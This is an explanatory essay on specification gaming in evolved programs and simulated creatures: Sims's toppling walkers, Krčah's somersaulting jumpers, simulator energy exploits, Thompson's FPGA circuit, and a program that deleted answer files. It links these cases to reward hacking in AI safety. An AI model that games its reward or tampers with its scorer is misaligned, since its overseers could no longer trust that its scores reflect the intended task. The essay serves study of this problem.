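# Evolved programs and creatures that gamed their fitness functions, and what researchers made of them before AI safety

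## How evolutionary search works and how a score can be gamed

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by a process like breeding. A computer generates a batch of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The related field of artificial life uses similar processes, mostly in software, to study how lifelike systems adapt. From the 1980s to the mid-2010s, researchers in both fields were repeatedly surprised by creatures, circuits and programs that scored very well but did nothing like what the researchers had wanted. Sometimes the cause was an error in the simulated world, and sometimes the score was calculated correctly but was a poor measure of the goal. The researchers usually fixed the fault and kept the story as a joke or a debugging tip.

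Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, later cited these stories as early examples of a general problem: strong optimisation of an imperfect measure tends to find the measure's errors, whatever the system or task. To learn whether the people who first ran into the failures saw them that way, one has to know what each candidate did, how the researcher scored it, and when somebody first wrote it down.

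### Breeding a catapult

Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a toy catapult in simulation. Every ball leaves the catapult at 10 metres per second, there is no air, and only the release angle can vary. A candidate's genotype is its stored description, here the release angle in degrees. Its phenotype is the catapult the computer builds from that description. The engineer also writes a fitness function, the automatic score used to choose which candidates reproduce. Here it is the distance in metres from the base of the catapult to the spot where the ball comes to rest.

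The run begins with a population of four random angles. The computer simulates a throw at each angle and calculates its distance with the projectile formula v² sin(2θ) / g, where v is the launch speed, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). It then keeps the two best candidates and deletes the others, a step called selection. Next it copies each survivor and adds a small random amount to the copy's angle, a step called mutation. The two survivors and their two altered copies form the next generation.

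| Generation | Angles (degrees) | Distances (metres) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 25, 60, 80 | 3.5, 7.8, 8.8, 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 25, 60, 33, 53 | 7.8, 8.8, 9.3, 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 33, 53, 42, 56 | 9.3, 9.8, 10.1, 9.5 | 9.7 |

Mutation is random, so some copies are worse than their parents. The 56-degree catapult in the third generation doesn't throw as far as its 53-degree parent, and the next round of selection will delete it. The average distance still rises, and the best candidate is already close to the true optimum of 10.2 metres at 45 degrees, though the engineer never had to give the computer that angle.

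Real evolutionary algorithms differ from this toy example mainly in size. Their populations are larger, and a genotype may hold thousands of numbers. Many algorithms also mix the genotypes of two parents. In genetic programming, the genotype is a computer program, and the fitness function may count the tests the program passes.

### Evolution without a target

The catapult's engineer is like a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals, a comparison taken from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The paper also describes a second type of digital evolution, modelled on natural selection. These open-ended systems have no goal and no explicit fitness function. Short self-copying programs, known as digital organisms, compete for limited resources such as processor time or storage space, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.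 Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution, not to design products.

Even a world without a fitness function can have a criterion to game, because experimenters often want to control something in it, and that control acts as a criterion. If a researcher deletes every organism above a certain size, for example, selection will favour any organism that is small when measured, including one that grows again afterwards.

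A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though an algorithm is only a list of unambiguous instructions. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result from theoretical computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The catapult's engineer, for example, knows every line of the code but still has to run it to learn which catapults it will produce.

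### When the score and the goal come apart

If the engineer also lets the length of the arm vary, up to 15 metres, a mutation will sooner or later produce a catapult with a 12-metre arm that topples forward and sets the ball down 12 metres from the base. The best possible throw reaches 10.2 metres, so the toppling catapult scores higher. Its copies fill the population, and after some generations none of the catapults throw the ball.

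The computer compared 12 with 10.2 and kept the larger number, so nothing in the process cheated in the ordinary sense. Words such as "gaming" and "exploit" describe the result without implying that a candidate had any purpose. The fitness function was flawed from the start, but it worked well while only the angle could change because the search could not reach the flaw.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave this kind of outcome its current name, "specification gaming", in a blog post of 2 April 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She used the term for solutions that meet the stated objective literally but do not solve the problem the designer had in mind, and she included evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness functions. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's site, defined it as behaviour that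 "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm got it by flipping the block over.

The terms were still unsettled just before that. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used "reward gaming" in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and "reward hacking" was also in use for the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a reward signal. They built a set of small test environments, each with a performance function that the learning system could not observe, so they could compare the reward a system collected with how well it had done what they wanted. Researchers in the 1990s had only a fitness score, and usually found out how well a candidate had done what they wanted by watching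 it move.

The name was coined after most of the cases it now covers, so a paper from 1994 may contain the idea without using the name.

The definition also has no sharp boundary. DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished experts with Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, but nobody calls the move gaming, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win the match. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves and the flipped block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The difference lies in what the designer intended, which isn't in the code, so for the older cases we need someone's account of that intention.

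### Three routes to an undeserved score

The toppling catapult is an example of a measure loophole, in which the computer calculates the score correctly but the score does not capture what the researcher wanted. In a simulator exploit, the high score depends on an error in the simulated world. For example, a bug might make the ball weightless whenever two parts of the catapult touch, so that it drifts for kilometres. In scorer tampering, a candidate changes or disables whatever computes or records its score. A catapult's control program might, for instance, overwrite the results file with the number 9,999.

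Each needs a different fix. A better formula for distance won't correct a simulator that gives the ball no weight, and neither a good formula nor accurate physics helps if the candidate can write to the results file. A single case can fit more than one definition, though. If the simulator gives a 12-metre arm no weight, when a real one would snap, then the toppling catapult wins partly because of bad physics and partly because of a bad measure.

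Krakovna and colleagues separate the same three difficulties: capturing the task in the reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing tampering. But they treat all three as specification gaming because they count the training environment as part of the specification. On this view, a simulator bug is also a specification error. Lehman and colleagues instead put fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing in one group, first headed "selection gone wild" and in a later version "misspecified fitness functions", and bugs in software or hardware in another, headed "unintended debugging". They have no separate group for tampering, and their first group includes an evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers.

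Social scientists had described something similar in human institutions long before. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control (Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the indicator and the process it was meant to monitor.

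Lehman and colleagues cite both laws as parallels to what happens in digital evolution. Steele stresses that the regularities Goodhart had in mind may be real but depend on the institutions in force when the data was collected. The catapults fit this description well, because distance was a real sign of good throwing among those with short arms and stopped being one when the arms grew. The mechanism differs in that a police force or a bank knows it is being measured and adjusts, while an evolving population reaches the same result through random variation and comparing scores. This suggests that the failure can happen without anyone wanting it.

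### The 2018 collection and what it can prove

Many of the best-known cases reached a wide audience through one paper by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Most had previously spread by word of mouth because they fitted badly into ordinary research articles. The three organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of the digital evolution community. They credit the idea to a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a laboratory at Michigan State University more than ten years earlier. They received over 90 submissions and put together what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people whose stories they accepted became co-authors.

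An early version of the preprint has 27 anecdotes and a later one has 32, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. The journal *Artificial Life* published the paper in its spring 2020 issue. Lehman and colleagues (2020) describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked, which is an advantage over the versions that circulate online. In many cases the person telling the story wrote the code, saw the creature fail and fixed the fault.

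But the sample is far from random. Contributors chose to take part, and the organisers then selected from their stories, favouring surprising ones. People rarely answer a call for anecdotes by describing a run that went as planned. The 32 stories also aren't all about gaming. One of the paper's four groups covers valid solutions that were better than the experimenters had expected, and another covers resemblances between digital and biological evolution.

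For the same reason, the collection cannot show how often evolved candidates gamed their scores. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way" in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners. Their long experience gives this judgement some weight, but it is not based on a count. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many runs somebody checked carefully, including those with nothing wrong, and a call for anecdotes does not supply that number. The collection is strong evidence that such failures happened in many laboratories and on many kinds of task, but they could have happened in one run out of five or one out of five hundred.

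The other difficulty is that memory is unreliable. Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures are the most famous in the field, published his work on them in 1994, 24 years before the preprint. Lehman and colleagues describe the oral tradition they drew on as prone to error and loss. Some of their anecdotes are supported by a paper from the time of the experiment, but others rely wholly or partly on recollection. For example, they cite a personal communication for the detail that robots drove behind a food source and so hid their signal lights from rivals.

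The date of an account therefore affects what it can prove. A contemporaneous account, published close to the time of the experiment, is evidence of what happened and of what the researcher made of it then. An account recalled twenty years later may be good evidence that a creature fell over instead of walking, but it is much weaker evidence that anybody drew a general lesson from the fall, because the person remembering has had two decades to pick up later ideas. Some of those ideas appear in the later version of the collection, where Lehman and colleagues connect anecdotes from the 1990s with "reward hacking" and "AI alignment", terms they take from the AI safety literature. Each case needs to be labelled contemporaneous or recalled before it can count for or against the claim that the field had recognised a general problem.

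Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. The flaw in the catapult's score looks obvious once the 12-metre arm has been explained, so readers may overestimate how likely a competent engineer was to foresee it or to understand at once how general it was. A 1990s paper that reports no gamed score can also mislead readers, because the laboratory may have seen several. By convention, researchers wrote up the final, successful experiment and left out the earlier ones.

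## Virtual creatures that fell over instead of walking: Karl Sims and his successors

Karl Sims partly broke with that convention. In 1994, while at Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine parallel computers, he published two papers on evolving simulated animals, one for the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference and the other for the Artificial Life IV conference. In both, he described precautions he had taken against unwanted results. His four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows creatures built from blocks swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and fighting over a green cube. His website also has a set of outtakes, the "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which he describes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". The site dates the film to 1994 but gives no separate date for the outtakes.

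This case is unusually easy to check because readers can compare what Sims published at the time with his later account in the 2018 collection of anecdotes, which he co-authored.

### How Sims bred his creatures

Each creature's body was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genotype was a graph, a set of nodes linked by arrows. Each node described one block's dimensions, the joint attaching it to the rest of the body, and a small control circuit. An arrow could lead back to the node it started from, so one node could produce a whole chain of blocks, as in a snake.

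Sensors in the blocks measured joint angles, contact with other surfaces and the direction of a light. The signals passed through simple computing units, which Sims called neurons, that could add, compare or store values, or produce oscillating signals. The output set the forces at the joints. Body and controller evolved together, and Sims did not specify legs, fins or a gait. He limited the strength of each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, much as a muscle's thickness limits its strength.

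A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation and their offspring filled the other 240 places. About 40 per cent of the offspring were mutated copies of a single parent, and the rest combined two parents. Sims ran each experiment for 50 to 100 generations and scored each creature on perhaps 10 seconds of simulated time. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

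Sims needed an automatic score because a run of 100 generations produced roughly 24,000 creatures, and watching each for 10 seconds would have taken more than 60 hours. He wrote that judging every trial by eye would demand too much patience. He inspected the most successful creatures from each run instead, so an unwanted method could spread through a population for many generations before he saw it.

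Sims acknowledged that an animator who uses evolution gives up some control in exchange for complexity that would be hard to build by hand, but keeps some influence by choosing the fitness function. He found the evolved control circuits difficult to analyse, and even counted it as a benefit that nobody had to understand them.

### Falling as a way to travel

Sims scored creatures on land by their speed, ignoring vertical movement. He used "walking" loosely to mean any way of moving along the ground. Lehman and colleagues recount that when he first tried this, he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid. They toppled over as the test began and gained their speed from the fall. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer.

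A simplified example, not one of Sims's creatures, shows why height raised scores so much. Suppose a uniform pole of length L is standing on its end. If it topples while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass moves sideways by L/2, which gives an average speed of L/20 per second over a 10-second test. A 2-metre pole therefore scores 0.1 metres per second and a 10-metre pole scores 0.5, though neither can walk. Any mutation that lengthens the pole raises the score in proportion, while a mutation that adds part of a leg may not raise it at all. A pole with enough energy to swing up on to its other end and fall again would move its centre of mass by 3L/2 and triple its score.

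Sims had used average speed over a few seconds as a stand-in for the ability to walk, and a tall body could reach that speed by falling over. The loophole was in this measure rather than in the simulated physics, since real poles fall over too.

To prevent this, Sims let each creature collapse before the test, as he described in the SIGGRAPH paper. He ran the simulation with the joint forces and friction switched off until the centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height, and then began scoring. On a flat, frictionless floor, the only outside forces on a falling pole are vertical, so its foot slides out from under it and its centre of mass drops straight down, leaving no sideways speed to carry over into the test.

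Sims described this behavior in 1994, so the basic story does not depend on later recollections. He gave it only two sentences, in a paragraph on how to set up the land environment. He wrote that creatures could reach high speeds "by simply falling over", but did not mention tall bodies or somersaults there. Those details come from the 2018 account.

Sims's swimming score had similar safeguards. He measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that a creature would score higher by swimming straight than by circling. He also gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. He presented both as ordinary design choices and did not say whether circling or coasting creatures had prompted them.

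Sims accepted some odd walkers. One kind waved an appendage in the air to rock its body forward, and another shuffled along on the corners of its blocks. A creature can keep rocking or shuffling after the test ends but can fall over only once, and the score from a single short test doesn't reflect this difference.

The fitness a creature gains by falling also depends on which part of its body the experimenter measures. Sims had treated falling as a nuisance to remove, but Riley (2015) studied it deliberately in *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a paper for a university course. Riley scored a simulated two-legged robot by the horizontal distance travelled by one point on its body, and varied the height of that point. When the point is well above the feet, falling flat swings it through 90 degrees and adds a large distance to the robot's score. Riley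 called the task deceptive because falling is a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but much worse than the best.

### The fight over the cube

In his other 1994 paper Sims had the creatures compete in pairs. A cube lay in the centre of an arena with one creature on each side of it. After 8 simulated seconds the program measured the shortest distance from each creature's surface to the centre of the cube. With d1 as the first creature's distance and d2 as its opponent's, the first creature's score was

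f1 = 1 + (d2 − d1) / (d1 + d2)

and the opponent's was the same formula with the distances swapped. If the first creature finished 1 metre from the cube and the second finished 3 metres away, the first would score 1 + (3 − 1)/(1 + 3) = 1.5 and the second would score 0.5. A tie gave both creatures 1. A creature could gain by approaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away, and Sims intended to reward both. When both creatures touched the cube, a further adjustment favoured the one that surrounded it more.

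A tall creature could do well in this contest by falling onto the cube. Sims called that an "inelegant strategy" and shaped the arena to discourage it. Each creature started behind an invisible plane that sloped upwards and away from the cube, touching both the plane and the ground, so taller creatures started further back. With a 45-degree plane, for example, a 3-metre pole would start 3 metres behind a completely flat creature, and if it fell forward, its tip would only reach the flat creature's starting point. Sims also let each body settle under gravity before placing it in the arena.

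Falling did not disappear completely. Sims's list of the ways creatures reached the cube includes some that stretched out while falling forward and landed on top of it. He gave no sign that he minded, and seems to have objected to falling only when a creature relied entirely on its starting height.

Unlike the walking test, the contest could also weed out tricks that depended on an opponent's weakness. Each creature competed against the best opponent of the previous generation, and in many runs that opponent came from a separate population that was also evolving. Sims reported that some strategies relied on a weakness in the other side and stopped working after a few generations, once the other side had changed slightly. This kind of competition cannot correct a fault in the simulator, because both sides can exploit it equally.

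### Energy from nowhere

Sims's simulator had such faults too, and Lehman and colleagues describe two. The first affected swimming. Sims initially used the Euler method, the simplest way to advance a physics simulation in small time steps. It calculates the forces at the start of each step, then treats speeds and forces as constant until the next. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when motion was fast. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy their muscles had not supplied, and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

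A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring illustrates the size of the error. Its energy should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + ω²h², where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second and h is the length of the time step in seconds. If h is 0.01, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4 per cent per step, and one that bounces ten times a second gains about 39 per cent. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but the example shows why selection for speed could favour a rapid twitch over a slow stroke.

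In the 1994 papers, Sims described the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, a better integrator that calculates the forces several times per step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length accordingly. The papers do not mention the Euler method. The two accounts are consistent if he changed the integrator before he published, though he did not write at the time that twitching swimmers were the reason.

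The other fault was in the code for detecting and responding to collisions, and it affected jumping. When creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw them into the air, in the words of the 2018 account, "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Sims had to correct the physics because these creatures did leave the ground in the simulation, and would have scored full marks even under a more careful definition of jumping.

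Neither anecdote appears in the 1994 papers, but both papers contain the same warning, word for word, and it fits both anecdotes. Sims wrote that bugs that let energy leak into the simulation, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called this "a lazy and often amusing approach for debugging" a physics simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. He was writing about errors in simulated physics and did not extend the claim to badly chosen scores.

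### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, later bred creatures to jump as high as possible in a different simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Krčah, he twice had problems with the fitness measure.

He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high when the test began.

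For his second set of experiments, Krčah scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, which surprised him. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and as it turned over, its foot, the block Krčah was measuring, swung high into the air. The account leaves the baseline for the tenfold improvement unclear, but if it was the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, an upside-down pole about 70 centimetres long would be enough to explain it.

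Sims had written down a measure for jumping in 1994 that sounds almost the same: the maximum height above the ground of the lowest part of the creature. On the most natural reading, however, the computer has to find the lowest part afresh at every moment. If hᵢ(t) is the height of block i at time t, the two measures are

Sims: the maximum over time of the smallest hᵢ(t)

Krčah's second measure: the maximum over time of hₖ(t), where k is the block that was lowest at the start

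Sims's measure is zero if any block rests on the floor, so the whole body has to leave the ground, whereas Krčah's requires only the block chosen at the start to rise. The table below gives illustrative scores, in centimetres, for three simple bodies. It treats the end blocks as points and assumes that the jumper's and the tower's centres of gravity are halfway up.

| Body | Krčah's first measure | Krčah's second measure | Sims's measure |
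|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 70 cm tower that stands still | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head, turning over | more than 35 | about 70 | 0 while either end is on the ground |

Sims's measure is better but still imperfect. During the somersault, the pole's foot may leave the ground before its head lands, and the pole would earn some credit for that gap. A tall creature could also earn credit by pulling up its legs faster than it falls. Sims's measure would not have helped against his own grasshoppers either, because their whole bodies were in the air.

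Had Krčah looked only at the scores and not watched the creature, he would have mistaken a tenfold improvement for a success. His published comparisons from the period also relied on scores. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008), the slides for a talk in September 2008, lists jumping as one of four tasks, along with walking, swimming and following a light. Krčah set a winning score for each task and compared algorithms by how many creatures they had to test before one reached it. The slides do not mention towers or somersaulting poles, and there is no reason to think that cheats affected those results. The detailed source for the jumping story is the 2018 account.

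### Buying the physics instead of writing it

Sims had to write his own physics simulator. By the end of the 1990s, researchers could buy one, or get a free version for academic use, and run it on an ordinary PC. Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with a commercial physics engine from MathEngine, their employer at the time. They published their experiences in 2001 in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* and were frank about the engine's weaknesses, although MathEngine had been selling it.

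Taylor and Massey wanted creatures that swam forwards, and scored them by how far their centre of mass moved during the test. Many runs produced creatures that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. In the early generations, when most random bodies hardly moved, one push was enough to win. After that the population often got stuck, because no small mutation led easily from a single push to a repeated stroke. Taylor and Massey tried Sims's method of giving more weight to speed late in the test, which helped somewhat, but one-push swimmers still took over fairly often.

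Other creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. One remedy the researchers tried was to score the distance covered by the body part that moved least. This makes sense against an unfolding body, since one end may stay close to where it began.

The researchers tested creatures for between 10 and 50 simulated seconds, but however long the test, they could never be certain that a creature would keep behaving the same way afterwards. Longer tests gave them more confidence but slowed down the process, because each generation contained hundreds of creatures to evaluate.

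In 2001, Taylor and Massey drew a broader conclusion from these cases than Sims had published. They wrote that, whichever fitness function they chose, it often seemed possible for a creature to earn a high score without behaving as they had hoped. They didn't think the problem was insurmountable, since a more careful specification could presumably detect every undesired behaviour and give it a low score. But they had wanted to describe a behaviour in general terms and let evolution supply the details, and writing a long, exact specification defeated much of that purpose. They also reported that simple scores sometimes worked perfectly well. They were writing about simulated creatures and used their own swimmers as examples, but they stated the problem in terms of fitness functions in general.

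Other failures came from the physics engine. Some creatures evolved movements with forces and speeds too great for the engine to handle in steps of 0.05 seconds. Errors accumulated until the program could no longer hold the joints together, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey said these creatures had "exploded". They stopped a creature's test if the engine produced too many warnings, and they also checked for impossibly high speeds. They later found that every engine they had tried was unstable in some situations, and they thought an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into them.

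Thomas Ray, another artificial life researcher, used the same engine but welcomed the instability that Taylor and Massey had treated as an error. He had no automatic score and chose the parents of each generation himself, picking the creatures he liked to watch. Some of these came apart in mid-movement and then pulled themselves together again, and he rejected only the ones that never recovered. Taylor and Massey note that he cared more about how the movement looked than about realistic physics.

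Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a subtler problem when they evolved soft robots made of small, flexible cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with few cells and shorter ones for robots with many, which it classed as less stable. Because evolution controlled the number of cells, a mutation to the body could also change the accuracy of the simulated physics.

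Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. As Lehman and colleagues explain, the long time steps allowed the lowest cells to sink into the ground between collision checks. The simulator then corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards. As an illustration, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink at most 1 millimetre between checks if the steps last 0.001 seconds, but 10 millimetres if they last 0.01 seconds. If the corrective push acts like a spring, the energy it releases grows with the square of the depth, so the cell could receive up to a hundred times as much energy with the longer steps. A cell landing on a real spring would have to supply that energy by compressing it, but the simulated cell sank into the ground without resistance and so gained energy it had not supplied.

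The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. A physical copy could not have moved this way, because a real floor would have stopped it from sinking in. The failure would have been an extreme case of the reality gap, the drop in performance when a solution evolved in simulation is run in the physical world. Cheney's team changed the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and recalculating the time step so that cells would sink less far.

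## Circuits that used the physics of the chip and the room: Thompson's tone detector and the evolved radio

A researcher can also avoid the reality gap by not using a simulator. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, evolved electronic circuits on a real chip and scored each one by measuring its output voltage. In his 1996 conference paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson explained that he wanted evolution to make free use of the silicon's physical behaviour, and did not want the chip to be just a fast way of running a designer's idealised model. Any physical effect that helped one of his circuits was real, unlike the energy that Sims's twitching swimmers gained from numerical errors in their simulation.

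### A chip that can be rewired

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small identical cells controlled by a memory on the same chip. The bits in the memory determine what each cell does with its inputs and which neighbours it takes them from, so writing new bits produces a different circuit. Companies often use FPGAs in prototypes and early products, where they may need to correct a design after building it, as Taubes (1998) explained in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine article based partly on interviews with Thompson.

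In ordinary use, each cell is a logic gate whose output is either high, for 1, or low, for 0. The transistors inside take a moment to switch, and during that time their voltage can be anywhere in between. Most designs therefore include a clock, a regular pulse that holds back the gates' results until the voltages have settled. Thompson provided no clock, so his cells could affect one another continuously, including through loops that led from a cell's output back to its own input.

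Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. Random strings were safe to try because no combination of bits could damage the chip.

The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock, or with external resistors and capacitors to time the waves. The circuit had neither, so it had to time them using only its own cells, and a signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds. A signal could cross more than 20,000 cells in one cycle of the faster tone, but Thompson's corner of the chip had only 100. Thompson wrote that many people had thought the task impossible.

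### Scoring the tone detector

The population was 50 circuits. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutated bits each. To test a circuit, Thompson's equipment played it ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, took a reading iₜ from the output during each tone t. The score was

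fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz tones) |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage is very different for the two tones. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so it doesn't matter which tone produces the high voltage. Partway through the run, the best circuits swapped the two.

Thompson chose the constants to stop useless circuits from scoring. A circuit that copies its input to its output cannot tell the tones apart, and it should score zero because a square wave is high for half the time at any frequency. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two waves. When both constants were 1, copying circuits scored well enough from this difference that the search got stuck on them. The final constants, which differ by 0.7 per cent, cancelled the effect. Thompson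 described this in two sentences, about as much space as Sims gave to his falling creatures.

The score also had to register very small improvements. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, and those runs failed.

In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying the input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in his photograph of the oscilloscope screen, but rare unwanted spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. He let the run continue, saw no further change and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

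Retellings give different totals because their counts end at different points. Clarke's *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* (2012) gives 3,500 iterations, while Taubes gives 5,000 generations. Testing 50 circuits for 5 seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about 14.5 days, which fits the two to three weeks Thompson reported.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell fixed. After many repetitions, and some checking by eye, 32 working cells remained.

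Some of these cells had no path of wires leading to the circuit's output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Holding the ones in the top-left corner constant did little harm, adding a stray pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. But holding one towards the bottom right constant severely degraded the circuit. That cell's own output wasn't connected to anything, though two other signals passed through the cell.

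Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one conductor induces a voltage in another. The cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose exact timing matters, so they may have acted by slightly changing how long those signals took to travel. It remained uncertain how the circuit measured the length of a wave. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the mechanism as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended storage of charge in a circuit's wires and transistors.

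### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

During the run, the chip had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit also sorted frequencies that were not in the test. Its output was a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for anything below 1.6 kHz.

Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit could keep time only by using properties such as resistance and capacitance, which vary with temperature. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and Thompson wrote that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

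He also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness. After 100 more generations, the population had fully recovered. When Thompson moved it back to the original region, the best circuit again lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly.

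Taubes described Thompson's circuits as much more fragile, writing that they stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if somebody loaded them onto another chip of the same type. This is an exaggeration for the tone detector, since Thompson measured a gradual loss of performance both when the temperature changed and when he moved the circuit. The description may have been accurate for other circuits. Taubes reported that some had come to depend on the activity of the PC running the evolutionary algorithm, and that one failed at a public demonstration after Thompson made a small change to the program.

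### Testing on many chips at once

Thompson told Taubes that the trouble was "overexploiting the physics" of the chips. He proposed, as he had in the original paper, to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and run at varying supply voltages, and to score it on how well it did across all these conditions. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then do badly on the others. The chips could work in parallel, so testing would take no longer. Thompson warned that this might not succeed, because he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions.

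By 1998 Thompson had a British government grant for this work and was using five FPGAs from different factories, including a few that were the equivalent of factory seconds. He called his apparatus for controlling the test conditions the Evolvatron. He wrote about the approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

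Repeating the original experiment soon became difficult because Xilinx discontinued the chip. Manufacturers also stopped documenting what each configuration bit did and began to encrypt the configuration files, so researchers could no longer evolve circuits by changing individual bits. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) resumed the work in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, after other engineers had deciphered the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

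Whitley and colleagues first designed an oscillator by hand, a loop of cells with no clock, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, so even a hand-designed circuit can depend on the individual chip. They then evolved an oscillator to produce a set number of pulses per second and tried it on three other chips. It gave no measurable output on two of them and a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. After refrigeration, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

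Each experiment with the tone detector took much longer, and Whitley and colleagues were still working on recreating it in March 2021. In May 2021, *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, was still inviting readers to repeat Thompson's experiment on modern hardware.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Layzell had also built his own hardware, the evolvable motherboard, which used a grid of electronic switches to connect plug-in components in any combination. He used it to try to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave without any input. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the circuit had ten transistors but no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing.

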